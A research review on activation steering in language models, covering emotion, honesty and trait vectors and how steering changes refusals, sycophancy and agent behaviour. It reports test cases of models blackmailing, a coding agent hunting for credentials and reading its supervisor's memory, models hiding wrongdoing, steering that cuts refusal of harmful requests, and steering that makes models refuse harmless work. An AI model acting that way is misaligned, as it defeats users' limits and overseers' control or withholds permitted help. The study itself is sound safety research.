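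Another possibility is that calm weakens both the pressure to succeed at any cost and the alarm that makes a model stop and check. The effect would depend on which matters more in a given situation. In the blackmail test, the model has little reason to take an extreme step toward its goal without that pressure. In the coding sessions, the harmful step may be just the next command, so alarm is the main thing that would prevent it. The result for "nervous" supports this, since blackmail increased when steering removed some of the model's hesitation. Sofroniew and colleagues raise a related worry about training models to stay composed, warning that a model without any negative emotion representations might fail to recognise or respond to a truly alarming situation.

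Positive emotions may also make whatever the model is considering more attractive. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity with an Elo score, the system used for chess players. Steering toward "blissful" on the words that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one it used to like equally. The steering strength was 0.5, much higher than in the other tests. If something similar happens when a coding agent considers a risky command, a pleasant emotion could make it more likely to run the command. But on this account, steering toward "happy" should also have made blackmail more attractive, and it did the opposite.

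Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions. They might instead track situations that people usually describe in emotional terms. "Desperate" would then stand for an agent running out of options, and the positive emotions for a competent agent with a clear path. The model would continue in a way that suits the situation, taking extreme measures in the first case and decisive action in the second. One argument for this view is that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both made the model more careful, perhaps because both suggest a situation that calls for care.

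Peiris also cites an episode in which the model tried to prove something that cannot be proved. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. This is weaker evidence, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. As a better test, Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes where the model hid its own wrongdoing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion vectors barely respond there, they are missing something important about the model's behaviour.

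Steering experiments could also help choose between the explanations. Researchers could require the model to reason before every command and then steer it toward "relaxed". If destructive actions still became more common, lack of deliberation could not be the only cause. Researchers could also vary the pressure in the coding sessions, for example by adding a deadline and repeated failures. If calm weakens the effects of both pressure and alarm, steering toward it should help more, or at least do less harm, when the pressure is high.

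### Whether two dimensions explain the effects

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Joy and calm are both pleasant, but joy is higher in arousal. If a steering vector's effects depended mainly on these two quantities, an operator could predict what a new emotion vector would do without testing every behaviour.

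Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They started with a collection of 211,225 short texts labelled by emotion. For each of 27 emotions, they subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts with that emotion. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1. They then looked for a direction along which the 27 vectors line up with the valence ratings, and another for arousal:

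w = Uβ

The columns of U are the main directions in which the 27 vectors differ. The weights β come from ridge regression, which fits the ratings while keeping the weights small. The researchers scaled both directions to length 1 and made them perpendicular. The emotions formed a rough circle when plotted along these two axes, as in a well-known psychological model of human emotion.

The evidence for the valence axis is stronger than for the arousal axis. Projections of 44,728 English words onto the axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Isolated words may be a poor guide to arousal, which depends more on context. Steering along the arousal axis did change the intensity of the model's writing, though it raised intensity much more than it lowered it.

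Even so, arousal had the more consistent effect on behaviour. The table shows results for Llama on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on a political opinion test that measures how often the model picks the answer matching the user's stated view.

| Steering along arousal | Harmful requests refused | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 61% |
| 0 | 86.5% | 78% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 84% |

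Higher arousal made the model more compliant in both senses, and lower arousal made it less so. Lower arousal also made the model refuse more safe requests. At −0.45, its refusal rate on those in XSTest rose from 8% to 86%. But at that strength, between 29% and 71% of the output under arousal steering was degenerate, which may account for part of the increase. At strengths up to 0.20, less than 2% of the output on the refusal tests was degenerate, and the effects were smaller. Steering by 0.10 in either direction changed the refusal rate on harmful requests by about 4 percentage points and accuracy on a mathematics test by less than 1 point.

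These results don't fit easily with those for Claude. Calm is low in arousal, so the Llama results suggest that steering toward it should reduce sycophancy, but it increased sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Calm's pleasantness doesn't readily explain the increase, because valence had no consistent effect in Llama. On a survey of opinions about language research, steering toward either positive or negative valence made Llama agree with users less often. The tests also measured different things, since Llama chose between fixed answers, whereas Claude wrote replies in which it could flatter a user without stating an opinion. If strong steering damages a model, the model may choose answers more or less at random, which would also make it agree with users less often.

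The coding sessions are just as hard to explain by arousal. "Relaxed" is low in arousal and "paranoid" is high, so from the pattern in Llama, we would expect the relaxed agent to hold back more, but it held back less. An emotion's position on the two axes is therefore not enough to predict whether steering toward it is safe.

Sun and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how emotions affect refusal. Llama's refusals mostly open with a few stock words, and 77.1% of them contain "I can't", which never appears in its compliant answers. Many compliant answers begin with "Here" or "Yes". Steering toward high arousal makes the refusal words less likely relative to other openings. At +0.30, the combined probability that a reply to a harmful request would start with one of the refusal words fell from 89.6% to 65.4%. The simplified model of steering predicts this reweighting of tokens.

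To test the idea, the researchers took 21 words typical of refusal or compliance and froze their scores at their values from the start of the reply. Without any steering, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random tokens had no effect, but that is a weak comparison because most random tokens are much rarer than "I" and matter less to any reply. Even if the explanation is right for refusals, it may not apply to coding agents. A command that deletes a folder doesn't start with "Here" or "I can't", so steering would have to affect the decision to delete in some other way.

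## Steering toward honesty and self-trust

Steering toward warmth can make a model agree with users who are wrong, and steering toward honesty may not be a safe way to correct this. Researchers build "honesty" vectors from very different data, and the vectors can change at least four things: whether a model states what it believes, whether it is correct, how confident it is, and whether it answers at all. Improving one of these can make another worse. Most experiments start from a model that is not honest enough, so there is little evidence about the effects of too much honesty.

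### Four things an honesty direction may change

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's bot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The bot has learned, correctly, that ibuprofen can make some of these tablets less effective.

| Property | In this conversation | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating its belief | The bot tells her what it has learned | Ask neutrally, ask again under pressure to lie, and compare |
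| Being correct | What it tells her is true | Compare with a reference answer |
| Confidence | It keeps to its answer when she objects | Contradict it without new evidence and count the changes |
| Willingness to answer | It doesn't just say "I have no comment" | Count the non-answers |

A bot can be honest and still be wrong if it has a false belief. A bot that says "I have no comment" to everyone is useless, even though it never lies or makes a mistake.

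Researchers have often treated tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives the example of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA measures how often a model gives plausible but false answers, not whether the model knows they are false. MASK makes the comparison in the first row of the table. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

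What a steering vector captures depends on the examples used to build it. A direction built from true and false statements should mostly track correctness. In many other studies, researchers tell a model to be honest or to lie and take the difference in its activations. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, warns that a direction built this way may encode compliance with the word "lie".

### Truthful answers and non-answers

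Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, gave an early demonstration of the trade-off between truthful and informative answers. They steered LLaMA 7B and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, they changed the outputs of some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens:

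1. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones by the head's output. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time.
2. They kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 48 of them in LLaMA 7B. For each one, they took the direction from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones.
3. At every new token, they shifted each chosen head's output x along its direction:

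x ← x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, so the strength α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on 15, which is far outside each head's natural range, but they shifted only a small share of the heads.

Two other language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so the main score is the product of the two ratings. Dividing the main score by the truthfulness score gives the approximate informativeness in the last column.

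| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 97% → 94% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

Steering clearly helped all three models at these settings, but Vicuna's gain is smaller once informativeness is counted. As Li and colleagues increased the strength in LLaMA 7B, truthfulness and the number of "I have no comment" replies both rose, while the combined score rose and then fell. When they steered individual numbers across many heads instead of whole heads, truthfulness reached 55.3%, higher than the 45.1% in the table, but the combined score was only 39.2%, lower than in the table.

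The direction also helped LLaMA 7B pick correct answers, so non-answers don't explain the whole improvement. On three other tests, where the model had to choose among given answers and could not decline, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

Whether a non-answer is an improvement depends on what it replaces. "I have no comment" is better than a wrong dose from the pharmacy's bot, but worse than the right one. A count of non-answers doesn't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could record how often steering replaces a correct answer with a non-answer. This would measure excessive steering, as the rate of refusing harmless requests does.

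### Favourite colours as a control

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tested whether honesty steering was too broad by asking the model questions whose answers the steering should not change, such as its favourite colour. The method learns small rotations and rescalings of the model's weight matrices instead of adding a vector, and a coefficient of +1 or −1 applies them in opposite directions. The training data consist of 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest.

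Clark tested the method on yes-or-no moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. Another 40 questions covered mathematics and arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red. Clark considers steering too broad if it shifts the arbitrary preferences. The table shows how many answers flipped in Gemma 3 1B.

| Method | Honesty answers flipped | Of these, in the wrong direction | Control answers flipped |
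|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompting | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Adding a steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The "wrong direction" figures are shares of all the honesty questions. AntiPaSTO moved honesty answers in the right direction far more often than prompting did, and its main score, which penalises control flips, was 6.9 times prompting's. But it fails the control test, because in 14 of the 15 models Clark lists, it flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers.

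The choice of control questions may partly explain this, because simple prompts also flipped more control answers than honesty answers in 14 of the 15 models. If a model barely prefers blue to red, a slight disturbance can change its choice. But in the one model where Clark also measured the change in odds, OLMo 3 7B Think, steering from −1 to +1 raised the log-odds of the labelled answer by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on mathematics and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. So in that model, at least, the direction's effect extended well beyond honesty. It may also have made the model favour particular answers more strongly, whatever the question.

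AntiPaSTO's results cover only the coefficients −1, 0 and +1, so they can't show where honesty becomes excessive. The scoring wouldn't reveal it either, because every flip toward the honest choice counts as a success, even in dilemmas where honesty conflicts with loyalty or with protecting someone.

### Self-trust under peer pressure

A model that trusts its own answers might resist bad advice, but it might also ignore good advice. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested whether steering could produce the first effect without the second. In the test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees how many of its supposed peers chose some other answer, without any argument or evidence, and answers again. A revision is harmful if it abandons a correct answer and beneficial if it abandons a wrong one.

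A revision is therefore harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Reliably blocking harmful revisions while allowing beneficial ones would require knowing whether the first answer was right. Hu measured how well a model's signals, such as its stated confidence and the probabilities of its answers, distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families.

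Other attempts to filter revisions had similar limits. A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier based on the model's written reasons for revising scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.

This argument applies to filters that act after a revision, but steering changes which answers a model revises. Hu therefore treats the mathematics only as motivation and tests steering directly. The steering vector is the average activation when the model is right minus the average when it is wrong. The table shows, in percentage points, how steering changed the rate of each kind of revision on ARC, a set of school science questions.

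| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Beneficial | Qwen2.5 3B: harmful | Beneficial | Qwen2.5 32B: harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −9.4 | −18.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +29.5 | −8.9 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −0.1 | −7.3 |
| +1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −7.4 | −4.7 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| +2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −23.6 | −12.8 | +7.2 | −3.3 |
| +4 | −7.5 | −3.8 | −63.1 | −30.3 | +20.7 | −14.3 |

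Hu concludes that steering changes how often a model revises, but not which answers it revises. At modest strengths, the two rates stayed close together. In Llama, a planned test confirmed that the changes differed by less than 5 points for strengths from −2 to 2. But steering hardly changed either rate in that range, so the result shows that the vector was a poor tool for selecting revisions, but not that it controlled them. A vector built from sparse autoencoder features, which pointed in a clearly different direction, was no better at selecting revisions.

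The two rates fell together most clearly in Qwen2.5 3B, though not equally. Without steering, the model revised 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones under pressure from its peers. At a steering strength of 4, it revised about 33% and 68%. Hu rejects this as a safeguard because it also prevents many beneficial revisions.

Whether that loss is worth it depends on how often the model is right at first. Suppose peers contradict every answer, and every change away from a wrong answer lands on the right one. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 ends with about 42 without steering and 67 with steering at 4. A model that starts with 80 ends with about 23 without steering and 67 with it. If the model ignored its peers, it would keep its original 60 or 80, so steering gives better results than ignoring peers only when the model is often wrong at first.

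Turning up "self-trust" doesn't reliably make a model firmer, let alone firmer only when it is right. At a steering strength of 4, the larger Qwen model made more harmful revisions and fewer beneficial ones. Its accuracy also fell in both groups of questions, which suggests that the steering had begun to damage the model.

Hu found that changing the information a model receives worked better. A panel that unanimously gave a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a panel with mixed answers. In simulated groups where most members started out wrong, the final consensus was right at most 36% of the time, and adding agents or a greater variety of models didn't help. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent this. Looking up the interaction in a drug database gives a pharmacy's bot information it could not get from greater self-trust.

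### Models that lie on purpose

Honesty steering has had mixed results when prompts give models a reason to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) tested seven models on the MASK benchmark. Steering at one layer lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 23.4% to 20.9% in Qwen2.5 14B, even though the researchers had tuned the layer and strength on part of the benchmark. Spreading the steering over many layers, with the strongest steering in the middle layers, raised honesty to 33.9% in the 7B model and 30.1% in the 14B model. The same method raised it from 20.8% to 38.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. A fall in honesty may therefore result from where the steering is applied, so it doesn't prove that the model was steered too far toward honesty.

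*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a test in which the system prompt tells the model about a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering with a fixed honesty vector raised the average honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, still below the 93 the model scored when the prompt told it to be truthful instead. Steering also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 13 points.

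*AuditBench* (2026) gives an investigating agent a set of models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. One of the agent's tools is an honesty vector, whose strength the researchers set by how well it drew out confessions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 35% to 39% of cases with this tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. A different honesty vector, applied with projection-based steering, raised the figure above 80%.

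In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. According to a summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning for honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, while steering had only a weak effect.

These tests are hard to interpret unless the models believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie don't believe the opposite. The blog version gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. If the training has changed its belief, "green" is an honest answer, and a vector that makes it say "blue" has improved its accuracy instead of its honesty. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) propose testing on censored Qwen3 models, because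 models trained to lie by researchers may not resemble naturally dishonest ones.

### How to recognise too much honesty

None of these experiments tests whether strong honesty steering makes a model tactless or leads it to reveal private information or confess to things it hasn't done. In the published examples in *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the steered models confess to things they had done or had learned to hide. The examples include no innocent models for comparison, so they can't show how often steering would produce a false confession. Results for caution and warmth can't replace direct tests of honesty steering.

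The three harms would also have different explanations. Blunt remarks and revealed secrets can be sincere and true, so they could come from too much honesty. A false confession isn't honest, so a vector that produced one would more likely encode admitting fault. This could happen with a vector built from scenarios in which the honest answer always admits a mistake.

An experiment could separate these cases by giving the pharmacy's bot three kinds of conversation. In the first, a customer accuses it of a mistake that its records show it did not make. In the second, a customer asks what a neighbour has been prescribed, and the bot could honestly reply that it can't discuss that. In the third, a nervous customer asks for an opinion on a poem, which the bot can answer truthfully in a kind or a cruel way. The researchers would steer the bot at several strengths and score each of the four properties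 separately, along with coherence.

They would need several honesty vectors built from different data, and a model prompted to be equally honest. They would also need control questions on arbitrary preferences, with starting odds similar to those of the honesty questions, so that both kinds were equally easy to flip. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement as strength rises | Too much honesty | Badly chosen direction |
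|---|---|---|
| Statements match beliefs | More often, or still nearly always | May not improve |
| True but private facts revealed | More often | May change either way |
| False confessions | Stay rare | May become common |
| Arbitrary preferences | Stay the same | May shift |
| Other vectors and prompts, at equal honesty | Cause the same harm | Often don't |

As with caution, the last row matters most. If every way of making the bot that honest also makes it reveal the neighbour's prescription, a better steering vector won't help, and the operator needs to make the bot less honest or add a separate privacy rule.

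## When a stronger push reverses the behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, a stronger push produced more of the trait until the model broke down. Sometimes, though, more steering produces less of the intended behaviour while the model still writes well. This reversal is easy to confuse with breakdown, because the behaviour becomes rarer in both cases. Cao and colleagues also counted fewer harmful answers at high strengths, but mainly because few answers of any kind were still coherent.

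### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic found several reversals when it studied why early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules to finish a task. In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and tried to read them from the live memory of the program supervising it.

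A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" activated on and off during the session. It peaked when the model proposed reading the memory. One might therefore expect that turning the feature up would make the model search harder. The researchers replayed the session with steering in both directions, and the search became less common either way:

- With negative steering, the model didn't consider the search and worked on the task by ordinary means.
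- With moderate positive steering, it often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to go on.

The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those at which the output degenerates. The number of credential searches would be about the same for both directions, but the results are very different for the user, because the positively steered model often also abandoned the harmless request to fix the bug.

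In some other settings, for which Anthropic published no figures, moderate positive steering made the forbidden action more likely. Refusals became the main response only at higher strengths, so the rate of misbehaviour rose and then fell as steering strength increased.

### Whether the feature carries disapproval

Anthropic believes that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. On this account, a weak push mostly makes the idea of the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. A stronger push adds enough disapproval to trigger guilt or refusal, which overrides the action.

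The supporting evidence comes from comparing the "unsafe and risky code" feature with the emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represent unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This fits the earlier finding that steering toward negative emotions reduced destructive actions, though rage is a different emotion from guilt. The cosine similarity for the top three is only 0.13. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would usually be less similar than that, but each of the ten vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The ten vectors are probably also similar to one another, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

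A more direct test would remove the negative emotion from the feature and steer with what remains. If Anthropic is right, strong steering should then produce more forbidden actions instead of refusals.

The rise and fall alone isn't evidence of disapproval, because the formula for how steering reweights tokens can produce the same shape. Suppose we treat whole actions like tokens, and let M be how strongly the vector favours each action. The model can use ordinary means (probability 0.70, M = 0), search for credentials (0.29, M = 1) or refuse (0.01, M = 3).

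| α | Ordinary means | Credential search | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 93% |

The search rate peaks at α ≈ 1.2 and then falls, because the vector promotes refusal even more strongly than searching. A model that starts near this peak would search less when pushed in either direction, as in the credential session. Disapproval could explain the strong effect on refusal, but other explanations would produce the same curve, such as the feature being only a warning that code is risky.

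### Anger and blackmail

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward anger in the blackmail test, blackmail was also most common at an intermediate strength (about 0.025) and declined at higher strengths. From the transcripts, they concluded that extreme anger disrupts the model's planning. At 0.1, the model wrote in a rage and told the whole company about the executive's affair, which destroyed its leverage.

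As with strong steering away from calm, the blackmail rate fell but the model's conduct did not improve. The same disclosure also occurred in some unsteered runs where the "calm" vector was unusually inactive, so it isn't purely an artefact of steering.

### Altruism and forgiveness in games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested whether steering changes what a model does with money as well as what it writes. They built a persona vector for altruism from Qwen2.5 7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the model play six games at steering strengths from −5 to 5. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player. The Ultimatum Game is similar, but the second player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

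Steering toward altruism had its strongest effects at strengths between 0 and 3. The model gave away an average of $15 in the Dictator Game without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Steering against altruism made the model slightly more selfish at strengths down to −2. Below −2, its offers in both games went up again.

Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may be a separate direction in the model's activations rather than the opposite of altruism. When they prompted the model to be selfish, its projections onto the altruism vector were about the same as with no prompt. If the vector doesn't encode selfishness, subtracting more of it won't necessarily make the model more selfish.

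The model breaking down could also explain part of the reversal. At strong settings in either direction, its stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A model that named random amounts would give away $50 on average, which would look generous compared with $15. At −3, the model still used the word "utility" about 1.5 times per answer in the Dictator Game, compared with 0.2 times without steering, so its language stayed self-interested even though it gave more. The Ultimatum Game is weaker evidence of generosity, because even a selfish player has reason to avoid an offer that the other player might reject.

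Steering toward forgiveness produced another kind of reversal, at strengths of 3 or less. As the strength increased, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the games that involved trusting, punishing or choosing a partner. A safety test that relied on the ratings would have missed this. With a partner who had previously kept all the money, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of about $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner and focus on what it might gain by investing.

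These results come from one small model, and the same judge rated the answers and extracted the choices. However, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues that also found reversals. For some concepts, described as "anti-steerable", the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

### Models that correct the push

Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 everyday topics while steering them toward unrelated ones. They set the strength for each steering feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!"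 and explained probability, although the steering was still on. Its score rose from 0 to 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Each of the four smaller models improved on its first attempt in less than 1% of answers. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers generated without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering led to repetition.

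Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart, without it detecting the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Steering therefore makes it harder for the model to recover.

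Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's text after three different beginnings:

| Beginning | Relevance of what follows |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, some internal mechanism that counteracts the push, or both.

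Other studies test whether models can detect steering directly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that some open models detect injected vectors at moderate rates with no false alarms. The paper also reports that this ability appears only after post-training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes this interpretation and finds no evidence that models' reports specifically track changes to their activations.

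Detecting steering reliably may not help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report steering, and the best detected it 95.5% of the time. They then steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because the trained models stayed fluent at steering strengths that garbled the original models' output.

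The practical risk for an operator who steers toward caution or calm is still unclear. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with steering for safety, but they steered only toward irrelevant topics. An overcautious answer stays on topic, so the model may have less reason to restart. Prompts can also increase restarts, which rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers when the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. A similar line in a pharmacy bot's system prompt could unintentionally weaken its steering.

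### Whether the usable range is narrowing

An online essay, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that models will become more resistant to steering as they improve. A useful push must be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the model keeps its abilities. If better models can recover from stronger pushes, the minimum useful strength rises, and once it reaches the maximum the model can tolerate, no useful strength is left.

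The essay reports a test of this on Google's Gemma 3 models, which were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The right answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk", and five simple programming problems tested whether the model still worked. The larger the model, the smaller the range of steering strengths at which it answered "owl" and could still program. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

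This is a small test of an unusual task. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make it especially hard to impose a false one. Steering toward caution or warmth doesn't have to override a stored fact. Commenters objected that the method was very simple, and that steering more layers or using better vectors might work. The author agreed that better methods deserved a more rigorous test, but replied that relying on a constant supply of them would be worse than having one method that keeps working.

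There is some support for the argument from a trait. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward and away from refusal. The peak effect shrank with size, and they summarised it as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the next and 0.08 for the largest, so almost all of the decline comes between the first two. It also has three adjustable numbers for only three models, so a close fit reveals little about larger ones. Ali and colleagues left stronger steering for later work. Their result therefore suggests that the same push does less in a larger model, but not that a stronger push would fail.

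Hao, Panda and colleagues' *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) appears to show the opposite. On multiple-choice questions, steering increased the intended behaviour at strengths from 0 to 2 in Llama 3 8B and from 0 to 6 in Llama 3 70B, with the same peak effect in both. In open-ended answers, coherence also fell more slowly in the larger model. But the 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched sideways, which would happen if raw strengths were on different scales in the two models. On MMLU, with vectors built from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the larger model's score fell by 8.4% while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%.

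The evidence doesn't yet show that the range is narrowing for traits. To find out, researchers would need to measure both limits for several traits in one family of models, using relative strengths. The upper limit should also account for lost knowledge, since the larger Llama lost more knowledge than the smaller one while staying more coherent.

### Why two measurements are not enough

In the example with three possible actions, the model searches for credentials 5% of the time at α = −2 and 7% at α = 3. Someone who tested only those two strengths might conclude that the strengths between them are safe, but the rate reaches 47% at α = 1. Similarly, testing the "angry" vector for blackmail only at strengths 0 and 0.1 would miss the peak at 0.025.

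Raj tested four models on open-ended questions without steering and with steering in each direction, at strengths chosen using multiple-choice tests. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. The average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so comparing only the two steered settings would have shown no effect. Steering toward refusal lowered the refusal score slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering away from it lowered the score to 2.25.

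Two good results say something about the strengths between them only if the behaviour can't change too quickly. Suppose its rate changes by at most L per unit of strength. If two strengths a distance d apart have rates r₁ and r₂, the rate between them can be no higher than

(r₁ + r₂ + L · d) / 2

In the example, L is about 0.34, so the results at −2 and 3 are compatible with a rate as high as 91% between them. If the measurements were half a unit apart, the rate between two neighbours could exceed their average by at most 8.5 percentage points. For a real model, nobody knows L in advance, and an S-shaped curve can turn steep after a long flat stretch. Two good results therefore cannot establish that the interval between them is safe.

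## How steering toward helpfulness and other traits changes refusal

Steering can give a model the right amount of a trait and still change which requests it refuses. Some vectors for traits unrelated to danger, such as conciseness, make a model answer harmful requests more often, while others make it refuse harmless ones more often. The usual explanation is that a trait vector can point partly along or against the refusal direction.

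### How overlap moves refusal

Steering adds αv to an activation, so it changes the activation's projection onto the refusal direction by

Δ = α · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where cos θ is the cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction. Take a trait vector of length 4 with a cosine similarity of −0.3. At a strength of 1.5, it moves the refusal projection by 1.5 × 4 × (−0.3) = −1.8. A vector perpendicular to the refusal direction wouldn't move it at all, at least at that layer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of −0.3 is very unlikely to be chance.

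The harm from a shift of −1.8 depends on how close a request already is to the point where the model stops refusing. Suppose the pharmacy's bot refuses any request with a projection above 4, and projections for each type of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Request | Average projection before steering | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and plainly worded | 7 | 99.9% | 88% |
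| Dangerous but disguised | 5 | 84% | 21% |
| Harmless but alarming | 3 | 16% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |

The same push lowers refusal by about 11 percentage points on plain dangerous requests and 63 on disguised ones, so a safety test with only plain requests would miss most of the damage. The push also eliminates nearly all of the bot's over-refusal, so someone who measured only helpfulness would see an improvement.

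### Nine traits in six models

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this explanation with vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate. The researchers steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave each model harmful requests from a standard safety test, in plain wording and in two adversarial versions meant to get around refusal.

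Steering raised the rate of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The average change in either direction, across traits and steering strengths, was much smaller. Depending on the model, it was between 1.5 and 4.2 points on plain requests and between 1.4 and 20.6 on adversarial ones.

A trait's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it changed refusal. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally produced more harmful answers, as one might expect of an agreeable model. But vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems both made models refuse more.

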